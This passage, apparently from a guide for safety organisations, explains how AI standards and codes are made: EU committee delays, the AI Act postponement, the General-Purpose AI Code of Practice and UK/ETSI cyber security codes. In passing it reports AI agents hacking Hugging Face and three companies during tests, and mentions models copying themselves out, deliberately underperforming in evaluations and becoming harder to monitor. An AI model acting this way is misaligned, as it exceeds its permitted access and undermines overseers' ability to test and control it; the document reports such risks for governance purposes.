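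The draft European standard lets companies add its requirements to management systems they already have, and its annexes match its clauses with ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. But drafters who copy a paragraph from an international standard may import a definition of risk that doesn't fit the law, even though every sentence in the paragraph looks sensible.

### Missed deadlines

The first request set a deadline of 30 April 2025. Pouget and colleagues trace how the expected date moved:

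- In August 2024, the chair of JTC 21 expected the standards by the end of 2025.
- In November 2024, he said late 2025 or early 2026.
- In April 2025, CEN-CENELEC said that some of the work would continue into 2026.
- In May 2025, media reports on an internal timetable put most of the standards shortly after 2 August 2026, the date on which the first high-risk duties were due to begin. Even then they would cover only part of the law's requirements.

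The replacement request of June 2025 set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, which CEN and CENELEC also missed. Missing a deadline has no automatic consequence, and the request stays in effect. European standards bodies had also been late with standards for medical devices and radio equipment, though the AI committee's subject was unusually unsettled.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise their committees, agreed on emergency measures, set out in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. They asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts. This group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for information and final comments. The boards also decided that, after a positive enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish a standard without the formal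 vote. The committee would leave the enquiry comments for the next version. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

Both measures face good objections. A small group can write faster because fewer people have to agree, but fewer people can then spot a mistake. Experts outside the group see a nearly finished text and have little time to comment. The experts with the most time for committee work are likely to be those already active, many of whom have employers who pay for that time. A part-time contributor from a safety organisation would have more trouble keeping a clause in the draft.

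Skipping the vote removes the main reason to take enquiry comments seriously, because a country can no longer vote "no" if its comment is rejected. A country that wants a change would therefore have to vote against the draft at enquiry, even if it likes most of the text. The next version could include the change, but the Commission would first have to assess and cite that version, and by then companies would have arranged their work around the old one.

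CEN-CENELEC replies that the drafts still go to the working groups, the enquiry stays open to everybody, and the measures are exceptional and temporary. Delay also harms people, because without a standard each company interprets the Act for itself, and a careless company may interpret it loosely.

CEN and CENELEC didn't skip the vote for EN 18286. The working group reviewed the enquiry comments, and the national bodies then held a formal vote. The small drafting group is harder to trace, because the announcement doesn't name the six drafts. The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, was still a working draft in October 2025 and went out for enquiry in May 2026, so the group may have helped with it. In mid-2026 the drafts stood as follows:

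| Draft | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry until the end of July 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry from 7 May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, the automatic recording of what a system does | Enquiry from 28 May 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Managing bias | Working draft circulated in March 2026 |

The dates for cybersecurity and logging come from CEN-CENELEC's records for *prEN 18282* (2026) and *prEN 18229-1* (2026). Skipping the formal vote could matter for these enquiries and the one on risk management.

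### The postponement

The EU legislature moved the deadlines for companies instead. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, reached a deal on 7 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, just before the first high-risk duties would otherwise have applied on 2 August.

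The rules for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment, credit and education now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than originally planned. The rules for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, were delayed by a year, to 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the recitals, the opening section that gives the law's reasons, attribute the delay to late standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, so companies will have to comply even if the remaining standards are late again.

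Pouget and colleagues suggest that providers need the standards about a year before their duties begin. By that measure, a company with a recruitment tool would need the full set by December 2026. By then it had a cited standard for its management system, but the draft on risk management had gone out for enquiry only that summer.

The postponement also affects which systems the standards will cover. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date generally falls under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities have a separate rule. Each month of delay therefore lets companies put more systems on the market that may never have to meet the requirements. This gives an organisation trying to reduce harm a reason not to hold up a decent standard for small improvements in wording.

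### What citation changes in law

A cited standard remains voluntary, but it is also part of EU law. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, established this in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish dispute over crushed stone used under a building. It held that it could interpret a harmonised standard whose reference the Commission had published, because the standard had legal effects. If companies and inspectors disagreed about a clause in EN 18286, a national court could therefore ask the Court of Justice what the clause meant.

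The Court did not, however, treat the presumption attached to the standard as settling whether the stone was good enough under the contract of sale. By the same reasoning, a hospital could probably still sue the supplier of a faulty triage system for breach of contract, even if the supplier had followed every relevant standard.

The ruling also put more responsibility on the Commission. A private association writes the text, but the Commission gives it legal force, so it must monitor the work and check the result. The Commission says that after the judgment it revised its template for requests, gave its officials guidance on checking standards, and began publishing references in the legislative part of the Official Journal. It also links its strong involvement in JTC 21 to this closer oversight. For contributors, this means a clause needs to satisfy lawyers as well as engineers, because a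 vague compromise that would be harmless in an ordinary industry standard could become a problem once courts have to interpret it.

*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) arose after the Commission refused to give two non-profit organisations copies of harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety. The Court of Justice ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure because people should have free access to the law. Standards bodies have traditionally sold these documents, so the ruling threatens part of their income.

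The Commission reads the judgment narrowly, holding that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the public has no equivalent right to see drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. On this reading, the ruling began to apply to EN 18286 in October 2026, but the arguments that produced the standard stayed confidential. Researchers can find out what the committee decided but not who deleted a clause or why, which makes it much harder to learn from an unsuccessful proposal.

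### If a standard fails

The Commission can decline to cite a standard it finds inadequate and wait for a better version. Article 41 of the Act also lets it adopt "common specifications", which are technical requirements that it issues itself. Like harmonised standards, these carry a presumption of conformity, but companies have less freedom to depart from them because a provider that doesn't follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

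The European Commission may adopt common specifications if, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline or fail to address fundamental rights adequately. It must also find that no suitable standard has been cited or is likely to be cited within a reasonable time. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans for common specifications at that stage, but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory.

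With common specifications, an outside organisation would have to convince the Commission, because there would be no enquiry among 34 national standards bodies and no working group to join. The Commission could keep a demanding clause that a consensus committee would have dropped, or leave out a good one without answering any country's comment. Safety organisations with good contacts in Brussels might prefer this, but they would lose a procedure in which others can catch their mistakes.

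After the Commission cites a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object if it thinks the standard doesn't fully satisfy the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A charity can't start this procedure itself. It would have to persuade a government or the Parliament that, for instance, the standard allowed providers to rely on tests that models had already memorised. Withdrawing the citation would remove the presumption of conformity, but JTC 21 would still have to write a better test into the standard.

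The Commission has proposed reforming the whole standards system to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The reform would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission can use common specifications, and provide free access to standards developed under EU law. It would also let other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised, and AI safety could meet both conditions. Parliament and the Council still have to agree to the proposal.

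## Contributing to the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

JTC 21's standards for high-risk systems don't cover the separate duties of companies that develop general-purpose models. These models can do many tasks, and other companies build them into products, like the language model inside the hospital's triage system. The Commission sent its first request for standards about seven months before EU lawmakers agreed on the AI Act's chapter on such models. The duties of these models' developers began on 2 August 2025. At the pace of EN 18286, a standard would have come far too late, but a small group could write a code of practice in about a year.

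### The legal basis

Article 53 of the Act applies to nearly every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider has to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Some of these requirements don't apply to open-source models.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, roughly those capable enough to cause harm that affects the whole EU market. Providers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

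Article 56 makes the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, responsible for getting codes of practice written. The AI Office may invite model providers and national authorities to take part, while civil society, academics and others may "support the process". Article 56 set a deadline of 2 May 2025. If no adequate code was ready by August, the Commission could impose common rules, so a company that disliked the Code couldn't count on avoiding rules by waiting for it to fail.

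The Code gives companies less legal protection than a cited standard. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The benefits of signing are mostly practical. The European Commission promises to focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the Code, and Article 101 requires it to take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's guidance.

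Suppose the AI Office doubts that a company properly tested whether its model could help with cyberattacks. If the company signed the Code, it can show that it ran the Code's tests. Officials will probably start from that evidence, but they can still conclude that the tests didn't satisfy Article 55. If the company had followed a cited standard that covered the testing duty, officials would first have to overcome the presumption of conformity.

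### How outsiders took part

The AI Office launched the drafting process in July 2024 and appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists the four working groups they ran. One covered transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models. The other three dealt only with systemic risk, covering risk assessment, technical measures and governance.

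An organisation that joined didn't need a national standards body to appoint it. It received each draft, could send written comments and could attend the meetings of the working groups. DLA Piper (2024) put the number of stakeholders in the first round of meetings at nearly a thousand, and the Commission later counted more than 1,400 participants over the whole process. The drafts came out as follows:

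- **14 November 2024:** The chairs published the first draft, which drew on nearly 430 submissions, according to the summary of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Participants had two weeks to comment through an online platform, as *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* explains.
- **December 2024:** In the second draft, the chairs reorganised the text into objectives, commitments and measures, according to the European Commission.
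- **11 March 2025:** The third draft appeared, with comments due by 30 March.
- **10 July 2025:** The Commission published the final Code, ten weeks after the deadline in Article 56 and about three weeks before the duties began.

Over the three rounds, the experts held 40 workshops and received more than 1,600 written submissions, or over 120 per expert. With only a few weeks between drafts, they can't have studied every submission closely. Contributors were probably most effective when they named the measure they wanted to change and supplied replacement text. The AI Standards Lab's catalogue was meant to make this kind of work easier.

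### Who held the pen

Nine of the thirteen experts wrote the safety chapter. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the three working groups, each with two vice-chairs. To get a sentence into a JTC 21 standard, an expert from a safety organisation has to persuade the rest of the working group and then 34 national standards bodies. For the Code, such an expert had to persuade a few people, most of whom already knew the research.

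Allies mattered less here because participants had no vote and the chairs could set a comment aside without resolving "sustained opposition". But this also disadvantaged outsiders, because a safety organisation couldn't ask its country to vote against the draft if the chairs rejected its comment.

Model providers had a different kind of influence because the code was voluntary and needed their signatures, whereas CEN and CENELEC can publish a standard without any company signing it. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all refused to sign, almost nobody in the AI Office's target group would have promised to follow the code. The chairs could take this risk into account without any provider openly threatening to refuse.

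The published drafts also made the process easier to follow than JTC 21's. Outsiders could see which measures had changed and complain before the next version, although they often couldn't see whose comments had caused the changes.

### What the safety chapter requires

The final chapter has ten commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces them along with a statement from the chairs and vice-chairs. In outline, a signatory with a systemic-risk model promises to do the following:

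1. Write a safety and security framework, which describes how it will manage systemic risks. It must include an estimate of when the company expects to have a model in a higher risk tier than any of its existing ones. The company reviews the framework at least once a year and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.
2. Identify the risks. Every signatory has to consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, drawing on a longer list that includes threats to infrastructure, privacy and democratic processes.
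3. Analyse each risk by gathering background information, testing the model, working out how the harm could happen, and estimating its probability and severity. The estimate can be as rough as "moderate". The company keeps monitoring the model after release.
4. Decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it set in its framework, and go ahead only if they are.
5. Put safeguards in place that can withstand people trying to get around them, such as filtering the model's answers or giving only vetted users access at first.
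6. Protect the model against theft. The company has to plan for attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend, and for the possibility that the model copies itself out. This commitment doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download.
7. Send the AI Office a model report by the time of release, explaining why the risks are acceptable and what would change that conclusion. The report includes test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith.
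8. Assign responsibility for overseeing, managing, monitoring and checking systemic risk, and give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power.
9. Report serious incidents. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The clock starts when the company learns that its model was involved.
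10. Keep records, and publish summaries of the framework and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The fourth commitment concerns what risk is "acceptable". The company has to define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Suppose a company's top tier for cyberattacks starts when a model can break into half of a set of realistic test networks without help. A model that breaks into 45% hasn't reached that tier, but the company should probably apply the stricter safeguards anyway, because the Code requires a safety margin in case customers get more out of the model than its developer did. The company still chooses the 50% threshold, as it would under the draft European standard on risk management, but under the Code the AI Office gets to read its justification.

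In several ways, the Code suits safety research better than the standards do. The Commission's standardisation request ties the "state of the art" to consolidated findings, whereas the Code defines it as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology". Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques to reduce the chance that a model deliberately underperforms in a test. A finding from last year that would be too new for JTC 21 could therefore affect what a signatory has to do now. However, nobody can be sure which techniques count as state of the art in a given month, and a company and the AI Office may well disagree.

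The chairs also didn't have to follow the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards, which favours requirements on products over requirements on companies. The Code gives example qualifications for the people who test models, such as a PhD or three years of relevant work, and treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations. It also requires outside evaluators to be financially independent of the company. A reviewer could object to all of these provisions in a harmonised standard.

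The Code's rules on benchmark leakage are weaker than those in the invented triage clause. The Code requires evaluations to have "internal validity" and mentions keeping test data out of training as one way to show it, but it doesn't require a specific number of new test cases or set a pass mark. It does bar companies from training their models on outside evaluators' tests without permission.

### How outside evaluation changed across the drafts

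The chairs' first draft required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for instance by the AI Office and outside evaluators. The Decoder pointed out at the time that the Act doesn't require such outside tests. Recital 114 mentions independent testing only as one option.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, welcomed changes in the third draft that made it harder for companies to exempt themselves, so companies must have gained more room to do so by the second draft. In the last round, interface, a European think tank, proposed requiring outside assessment by default and exempting a company only if it couldn't find a qualified assessor within four weeks.

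The final text is close to this. A company must have outside evaluators test the model before release unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one, or the company has searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code's example of a sufficient search is a public call open for 20 business days. If the search fails, the company must account for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

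The match between interface's proposal and the exemption doesn't prove that the proposal was the cause. Others may have asked for the same thing, and four weeks is a fairly obvious length for a search. The think tank also wanted the AI Office to accredit assessors, but in the final Code, companies choose the evaluators themselves and explain the choice in the model report.

The final Code also requires companies to let outside evaluators test the released model free of charge, as well as a version with as few safeguards as possible. A company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. This makes it much harder for a company to rely only on one friendly evaluator it has hired.

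The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* included provisional examples of key performance indicators, which were meant to show whether a company had kept a commitment. Some were numerical, and the draft invited comments on them. The chairs dropped all the indicators from the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), strengthened the reporting commitments instead, and told participants not to expect any indicators in the final Code. LexisNexis (2025) described the third draft as a move from prescriptive rules towards results, with more freedom for companies in how to achieve them.

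There is a reasonable case for leaving out indicators, because a numerical target for testing could be obsolete within a year and companies would keep aiming at it. But without indicators, the AI Office has to read a long report and judge whether the company did enough, which takes more expertise than checking a number and leaves more to argue about.

### Who signed

The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

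Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek hadn't signed by January 2026, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. All four companies still have to obey the Act if they offer general-purpose models in the EU.

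For the year from August 2025, providers could sign the code with little risk before implementing all of it, because the AI Office promised to treat them as acting in good faith. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

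The first formal requests for information went out that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Some requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, all of which the Code covers. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published proper summaries of their training data or talked to the AI Office informally.

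By then the AI Office was also dealing with a more serious case. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Anthropic's models had hacked three companies in separate tests. Both developers told the Commission before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The ninth commitment is meant for roughly this kind of reporting, but telling the Commission first doesn't establish that they met the five-day deadline.

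Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the resulting inquiry in October. The AI Office had sent both companies requests about the incidents, on the advice of its panel of independent scientists. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) noted that lawyers disputed whether the Act applied at all. Some argue that it covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing, but do once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market.

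The Code seems clearer, because its signatories recognise that they should manage systemic risks during development as well as after release. But the Commission insists that the Code creates no duties beyond the Act's. If a court accepted the narrow reading of the Act, the Commission probably couldn't fine companies on the basis of their signatures alone.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more details, including how many incidents there had been and how they had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises these questions and an open letter from three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. The groups want the AI Office to use its full powers if necessary, including fines and removing models from the market. They also want it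 to be able to check companies' claims, such as those about test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

The text of the Code hasn't visibly changed since July 2025, but the AI Office has been working on how to interpret it. Signatories meet in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs, and CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes a July 2026 session on the safety chapter. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in October 2026, covers the eighth commitment and includes a detailed checklist for assigning responsibilities. Such interpretation can matter as much as the original wording, and it's harder for an outside organisation to influence because the taskforce is made up of signatories.

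### Criticisms and replies

Some workshops were only for model providers. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft appeared. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that large technology companies had privileged access.

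The chairs responded, in effect, by planning additional workshops for civil society and for companies that build on the models, as the European Commission announced with the third draft. Meeting the providers separately also made practical sense, since only they know how testing works inside their companies. But meetings in the third round couldn't fully make up for the workshop that providers had before the first draft, when the code's structure was still open.

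Other critics thought the chairs had conceded too much. The Ada Lovelace Institute described the safeguards in the third draft as "considerably diluted", with fewer risks in scope and apparently weaker protection for whistleblowers. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the working groups, objected that the draft had moved further from the spirit of the Act on transparency and fundamental rights.

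The final text supports some of this. For example, it lists discrimination only as an example of a risk to consider, not as one of the four that every company must assess, and a company may decide that it isn't systemic. The chairs had a legal reason to be restrictive, because the Act limits systemic risk to risks specific to the most capable models, and much weaker models can also cause discrimination. The text mentions protecting whistleblowers from retaliation only as an example of a healthy risk culture. The chairs acknowledged that legal protection was inadequate and recommended that the AI Office open its own reporting channel. The Office had done so by August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

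Companies complained that the Code was burdensome. The Commission replied that it is voluntary and only explains existing duties. This is formally correct, but companies that don't sign still have to satisfy Article 55, and the AI Office will presumably compare whatever they do with the Code.

The chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow the safety chapter, and they reduced some of its requirements for small firms. However, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's computing threshold within a few years. Rules designed for OpenAI could then apply to companies with far fewer staff, so the chairs urged the Commission to raise the threshold or make it easier for companies to show that their models shouldn't be covered.

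### From code to standard

Under Articles 53 and 55 of the Act, providers can rely on the Code until a harmonised standard for their duties exists. Once the Commission cites such a standard, providers that follow it get a presumption of conformity, which the Code can't give them.

The Commission doesn't appear to have requested such a standard yet. If it requested one at the start of 2027 and the work took as long as EN 18286 did, the standard would be cited in mid-2030. International standards may have an effect sooner, because the Code recognises that signatories may be able to use them where they cover the same subjects.

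A standards committee would probably start from the Code but wouldn't have to keep all of it. National delegations could reopen compromises that the nine experts settled, and measures that rest on recent research or concern a company's staff could fail the Commission's tests for harmonised standards. An organisation that had persuaded the chairs to include a measure would need to defend it again in JTC 21, or wherever the work took place, and would need national allies to do so.

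Before then, the AI Office has to review the Code. It has promised to do so at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. The chairs wanted independent experts and other stakeholders to have a say in these reviews, but didn't think each one had to be as thorough as the original drafting. The AI Office may also propose a streamlined process, so outside organisations could have less time and fewer meetings to make their case.

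## Contributing through British standards and government codes

The UK has no general law on AI, so a British company doesn't need a standard to show that it complies with one. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) leads on AI policy. DSIT's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* explains that a white paper set out five principles, including "Safety, Security and Robustness", which existing regulators apply in their own fields. Standards matter when a regulator refers to them in guidance, a public buyer puts them in a contract, an auditor certifies companies against them, or a company follows them because it also sells abroad.

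In January 2025 ministers promised binding requirements for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, according to DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025). The government's AI update of September 2026 still did not list a bill to impose them.

### BSI's committee and its place in Europe

BSI's AI committee, ART/1, is the British mirror committee for both JTC 21 and SC 42, the international AI committee. An organisation with a seat on ART/1 can help decide the UK's comments and votes on European and international drafts. According to BSI's *ART/1*, the committee can also produce its own British documents, but BSI describes its work as primarily international. ART/1 had 118 experts in 2023 (BSI, 2023). By June 2026, it had 110 documents in progress and 45 published.

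People without a committee seat can comment on BSI drafts by email or through an online form on the document's page. BSI provided such a form for *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 Information technology. Artificial intelligence. Management system*.

Brexit could have ended BSI's role in Europe, because CEN and CENELEC had written their membership rules for the EU and its close partners. In 2021 they created three categories of full membership. BFPA's *New membership categories pave the way for the UK* (2021), from the British hydraulics industry's trade association, describes the one that fits the UK, which is for countries that have an agreement with the EU and can show convergent or compatible market rules. BSI's membership in this category began on 1 January 2022. BSI's *Stability for trade and standards making* lists the rights it kept, including those to send experts, propose new work, run committees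 and sit on the technical boards. BSI's vote may count for less on standards that the Commission requests, since EU law reserves some of those decisions for bodies nominated by EU countries.

A British safety organisation can therefore help write standards for the AI Act through ART/1, even though the Act isn't British law.

BSI also has to publish EN 18286, the quality management standard, as a British Standard, and British hospitals can then ask their suppliers to follow it. Members in every category must withdraw national standards that conflict with European ones (CEN-CENELEC, 2021), so ART/1 couldn't publish a stricter British standard on the same subject if it conflicted with the European text.

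### Sponsored documents and the AI Standards Hub

BSI also offers a faster route, in which a sponsor, often a government department, trade body or company, pays it to manage the writing of a Publicly Available Specification (PAS). A technical author drafts the PAS, a steering group of experts settles the text, and outsiders can comment on a draft. This usually takes about a year. BSI Flex is a similar service for subjects that change quickly. BSI publishes a first version within months, then revises it in rounds, with a consultation on each.

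The sponsor chooses the subject and the timing but has to persuade the steering group about the content. A PAS doesn't have the status of a full British Standard, but it can lead to an international standard. PAS 55, on managing physical assets such as railways and pipes, appeared in 2004 and became the basis for one ten years later. A small charity probably can't afford to sponsor a PAS, but it can offer to draft one for a government department that can, or join the steering group.

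The AI Standards Hub helps people decide which of these routes to use. It is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, BSI and the National Physical Laboratory, supported by DSIT. Its staff publish landscape surveys, gap analyses and policy recommendations, and the Hub also runs training and an online observatory of standards, but it has no vote on any draft. In an evaluation of the pilot for the UK government, 67% of survey respondents agreed that the Hub was already helping the UK have an internationally recognised voice in AI standards, though their opinion is weak evidence that any standard changed. Interviewees said, more plausibly, that its training helped them find their way around a field they considered complex and sometimes excessively political.

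### How a government code became a European standard

The easiest way to contribute in Britain is to answer a government consultation. In 2024 a few respondents proposed wording on system design, and DSIT added a requirement in response that whoever builds or runs an AI system must make sure it can cope with attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. The requirement is now in a European standard that national standards bodies across Europe had to adopt by 30 September 2026.

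DSIT planned from the start to write a voluntary code and then take it to ETSI. It based its draft on guidelines for secure AI development that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had published in November 2023, with the backing of agencies from 18 countries. The rest happened as follows:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 May to 9 August 2024 | DSIT consults on a draft code with 12 principles and receives 123 responses |
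| 31 January 2025 | DSIT publishes the Code, with 13 principles, and an implementation guide |
| April 2025 | ETSI publishes the text as a technical specification, TS 104 223 |
| 8 September to 8 December 2025 | National standards bodies consult, comment and vote on a European Standard |
| December 2025 | ETSI publishes EN 304 223 |

DSIT's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) divides the 13 principles among five phases of a system's life:

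- **Design:** train staff about AI threats, design for security, assess threats and manage risks, and keep humans responsible.
- **Development:** protect the models and data, the infrastructure and the supply chain, document how the system was made, and test it.
- **Deployment:** tell users how the system handles their data, explain its limits, and help them after an attack.
- **Maintenance:** supply security updates and monitor the system's behaviour.
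- **End of life:** dispose of models and data securely.

Under the Code, the company that built the triage system for sorting patients' messages is a "Developer", and the hospital is a "System Operator". The developer has to record where its public training data came from, so that it can check whether somebody has planted malicious material there. The hospital has to test the system before using it and log what it does. Both have to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use.

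### What respondents changed

Of the 116 respondents to the question on DSIT's overall plan, 80% supported it. Support for each principle was between 83% and 90%. The detailed comments mattered more, and DSIT responded to them principle by principle, whereas JTC 21 gives outsiders no comparable response.

Some comments made the Code stricter. Developers now have to release cryptographic hashes, or digital fingerprints, so that others can check that model components are genuine. The draft had only recommended this. DSIT also added the thirteenth principle, on end of life, at respondents' request. Other changes weakened the text. The provision on being able to restore a system to a known good state went from a requirement ("shall") to a recommendation ("should"). DSIT also cut back its detailed provisions on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, after some respondents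 called them too prescriptive and pointed out that there was no agreed international framework. The Code still recommends independent security testers but doesn't require them.

DSIT had a lot of discretion in how it interpreted the responses. When asked whether the draft was detailed enough, 45% of respondents said yes, 32% said no and the rest didn't know. DSIT called this a majority in favour, cited it as a reason not to add sub-provisions, and commissioned the implementation guide instead. But even among those who said yes, the most common comment was a request for more detail. In a committee, the people asking for detail could have kept objecting until someone addressed their concerns.

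Contributors should also check the final text against what the government says about it. According to DSIT's response, the provision on continuously monitoring infrastructure changed from "should" to "shall", but the published Code still has "should", and so does the European Standard.

### What ETSI changed

ETSI kept almost all of the provisions word for word. Most of the visible changes are to the material around them.

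ETSI's April 2025 specification, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), listed 21 outside documents as normative references, meaning they were formally necessary for applying it. They included Google's guide to its own security framework and a beta version of OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. A standard that depends on a company's draft policy is hard to apply because the company can rewrite or withdraw the policy. The European Standard of the same title has no normative references and lists these documents only as useful reading.

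The European Standard also explains how its roles relate to the AI Act (a "Developer" can be a "provider", for example) and refers to a separate ETSI document on assessing whether a system conforms. It changes the Code's "UK consumers" to "consumers", and says that developers "can" share a log with users, where the Code said "may". JTC 21 made the same correction from "may" to "can" in the AI Act's definition of an AI system.

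The standard still contains some mistakes. In one place it refers to "the voluntary Code". More seriously, it defines "affected entities" as people and technologies that are "not directly affected by AI systems". DSIT presumably meant that they are indirectly affected, but the definition as written would include almost everybody. DSIT added it after the consultation, so respondents had no chance to catch the mistake. ETSI's committee and the national bodies of over 30 countries did have a chance, but they didn't correct it.

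### Why it was quick

ETSI's specification appeared eleven months after the consultation opened, and the European Standard was ready in under nineteen months. EN 18286 took more than three years from the Commission's first request to publication. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, gives 18 to 36 months as a common development time for a traditional standard.

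The main reason is that one department, DSIT, controlled the draft. It could accept a comment, reject it or move the subject into the guide without anyone else's agreement. DSIT also kept to cyber security, where experts already agree on a good deal, and started from guidelines that other governments had endorsed. The work took about two years, counting from those guidelines.

DSIT also made the text easy for ETSI to use. It had used "shall" and "should" in the standards bodies' sense from the beginning, and after the consultation it added a scope section and a glossary to bring the Code closer to the structure of a standard. ETSI's committee received a nearly finished document, whereas JTC 21 had to agree on most of its text line by line. DSIT says it chose ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. ETSI could issue the technical specification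 without a vote by national standards bodies. When it later sought that vote, it adopted the standard on the day the procedure closed, so late comments can't have changed much.

Still, DSIT had planned to submit the revised code to ETSI in September 2024 but didn't publish it until the end of January 2025.

Speed also narrowed the range of people who shaped the text. Of the 72 organisations that gave the location of their headquarters, only 7%, or about five, were based in Europe outside the UK. By the time most European countries formally considered the document, its content was largely fixed. Contributors therefore have a strong reason to respond to the first consultation, much as with NIST's early drafts in the United States. A good paragraph was more likely to influence the text if it went to DSIT in July 2024 than to a national standards body in November 2025.

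### What force the code has

The Code is voluntary. Some respondents wanted the government to make it mandatory, set up a certification scheme or promote it through public procurement. DSIT declined to make it mandatory. On the other two ideas, it promised only further work with certifiers and procurement officials.

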